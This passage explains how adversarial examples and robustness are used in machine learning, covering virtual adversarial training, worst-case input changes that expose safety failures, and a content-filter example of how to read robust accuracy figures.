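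Another use is learning from data without labels. Virtual adversarial training, which Kannan and colleagues compare with their own method, makes small, damaging changes to unlabelled examples and trains the model to give the same answers as before. It aims to reduce ordinary test error when labels are scarce, so developers can judge it by that error and do not need to show that any attacker exists.

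Searching for the worst small change to an input can also reveal safety failures worth investigating, even if that change would almost never occur naturally. For example, a slight change in a camera image might make a car ignore a pedestrian.

Averaging over inputs makes most sense in security when the attacker can't choose the input. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to harass a particular person by posting a compromising picture of them on a social media site that tries to block such images. The harasser can't substitute a picture of someone else. If each harasser has one picture and the filter has a robust accuracy of 90% on such pictures, it protects about 90 of 100 victims from this attack.

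That figure is meaningful only if the test allows the visible changes a harasser would accept, such as cropping or a coloured border, as well as small pixel changes. It also holds only if the harasser has one picture, because each additional picture of the same victim gives them another try.
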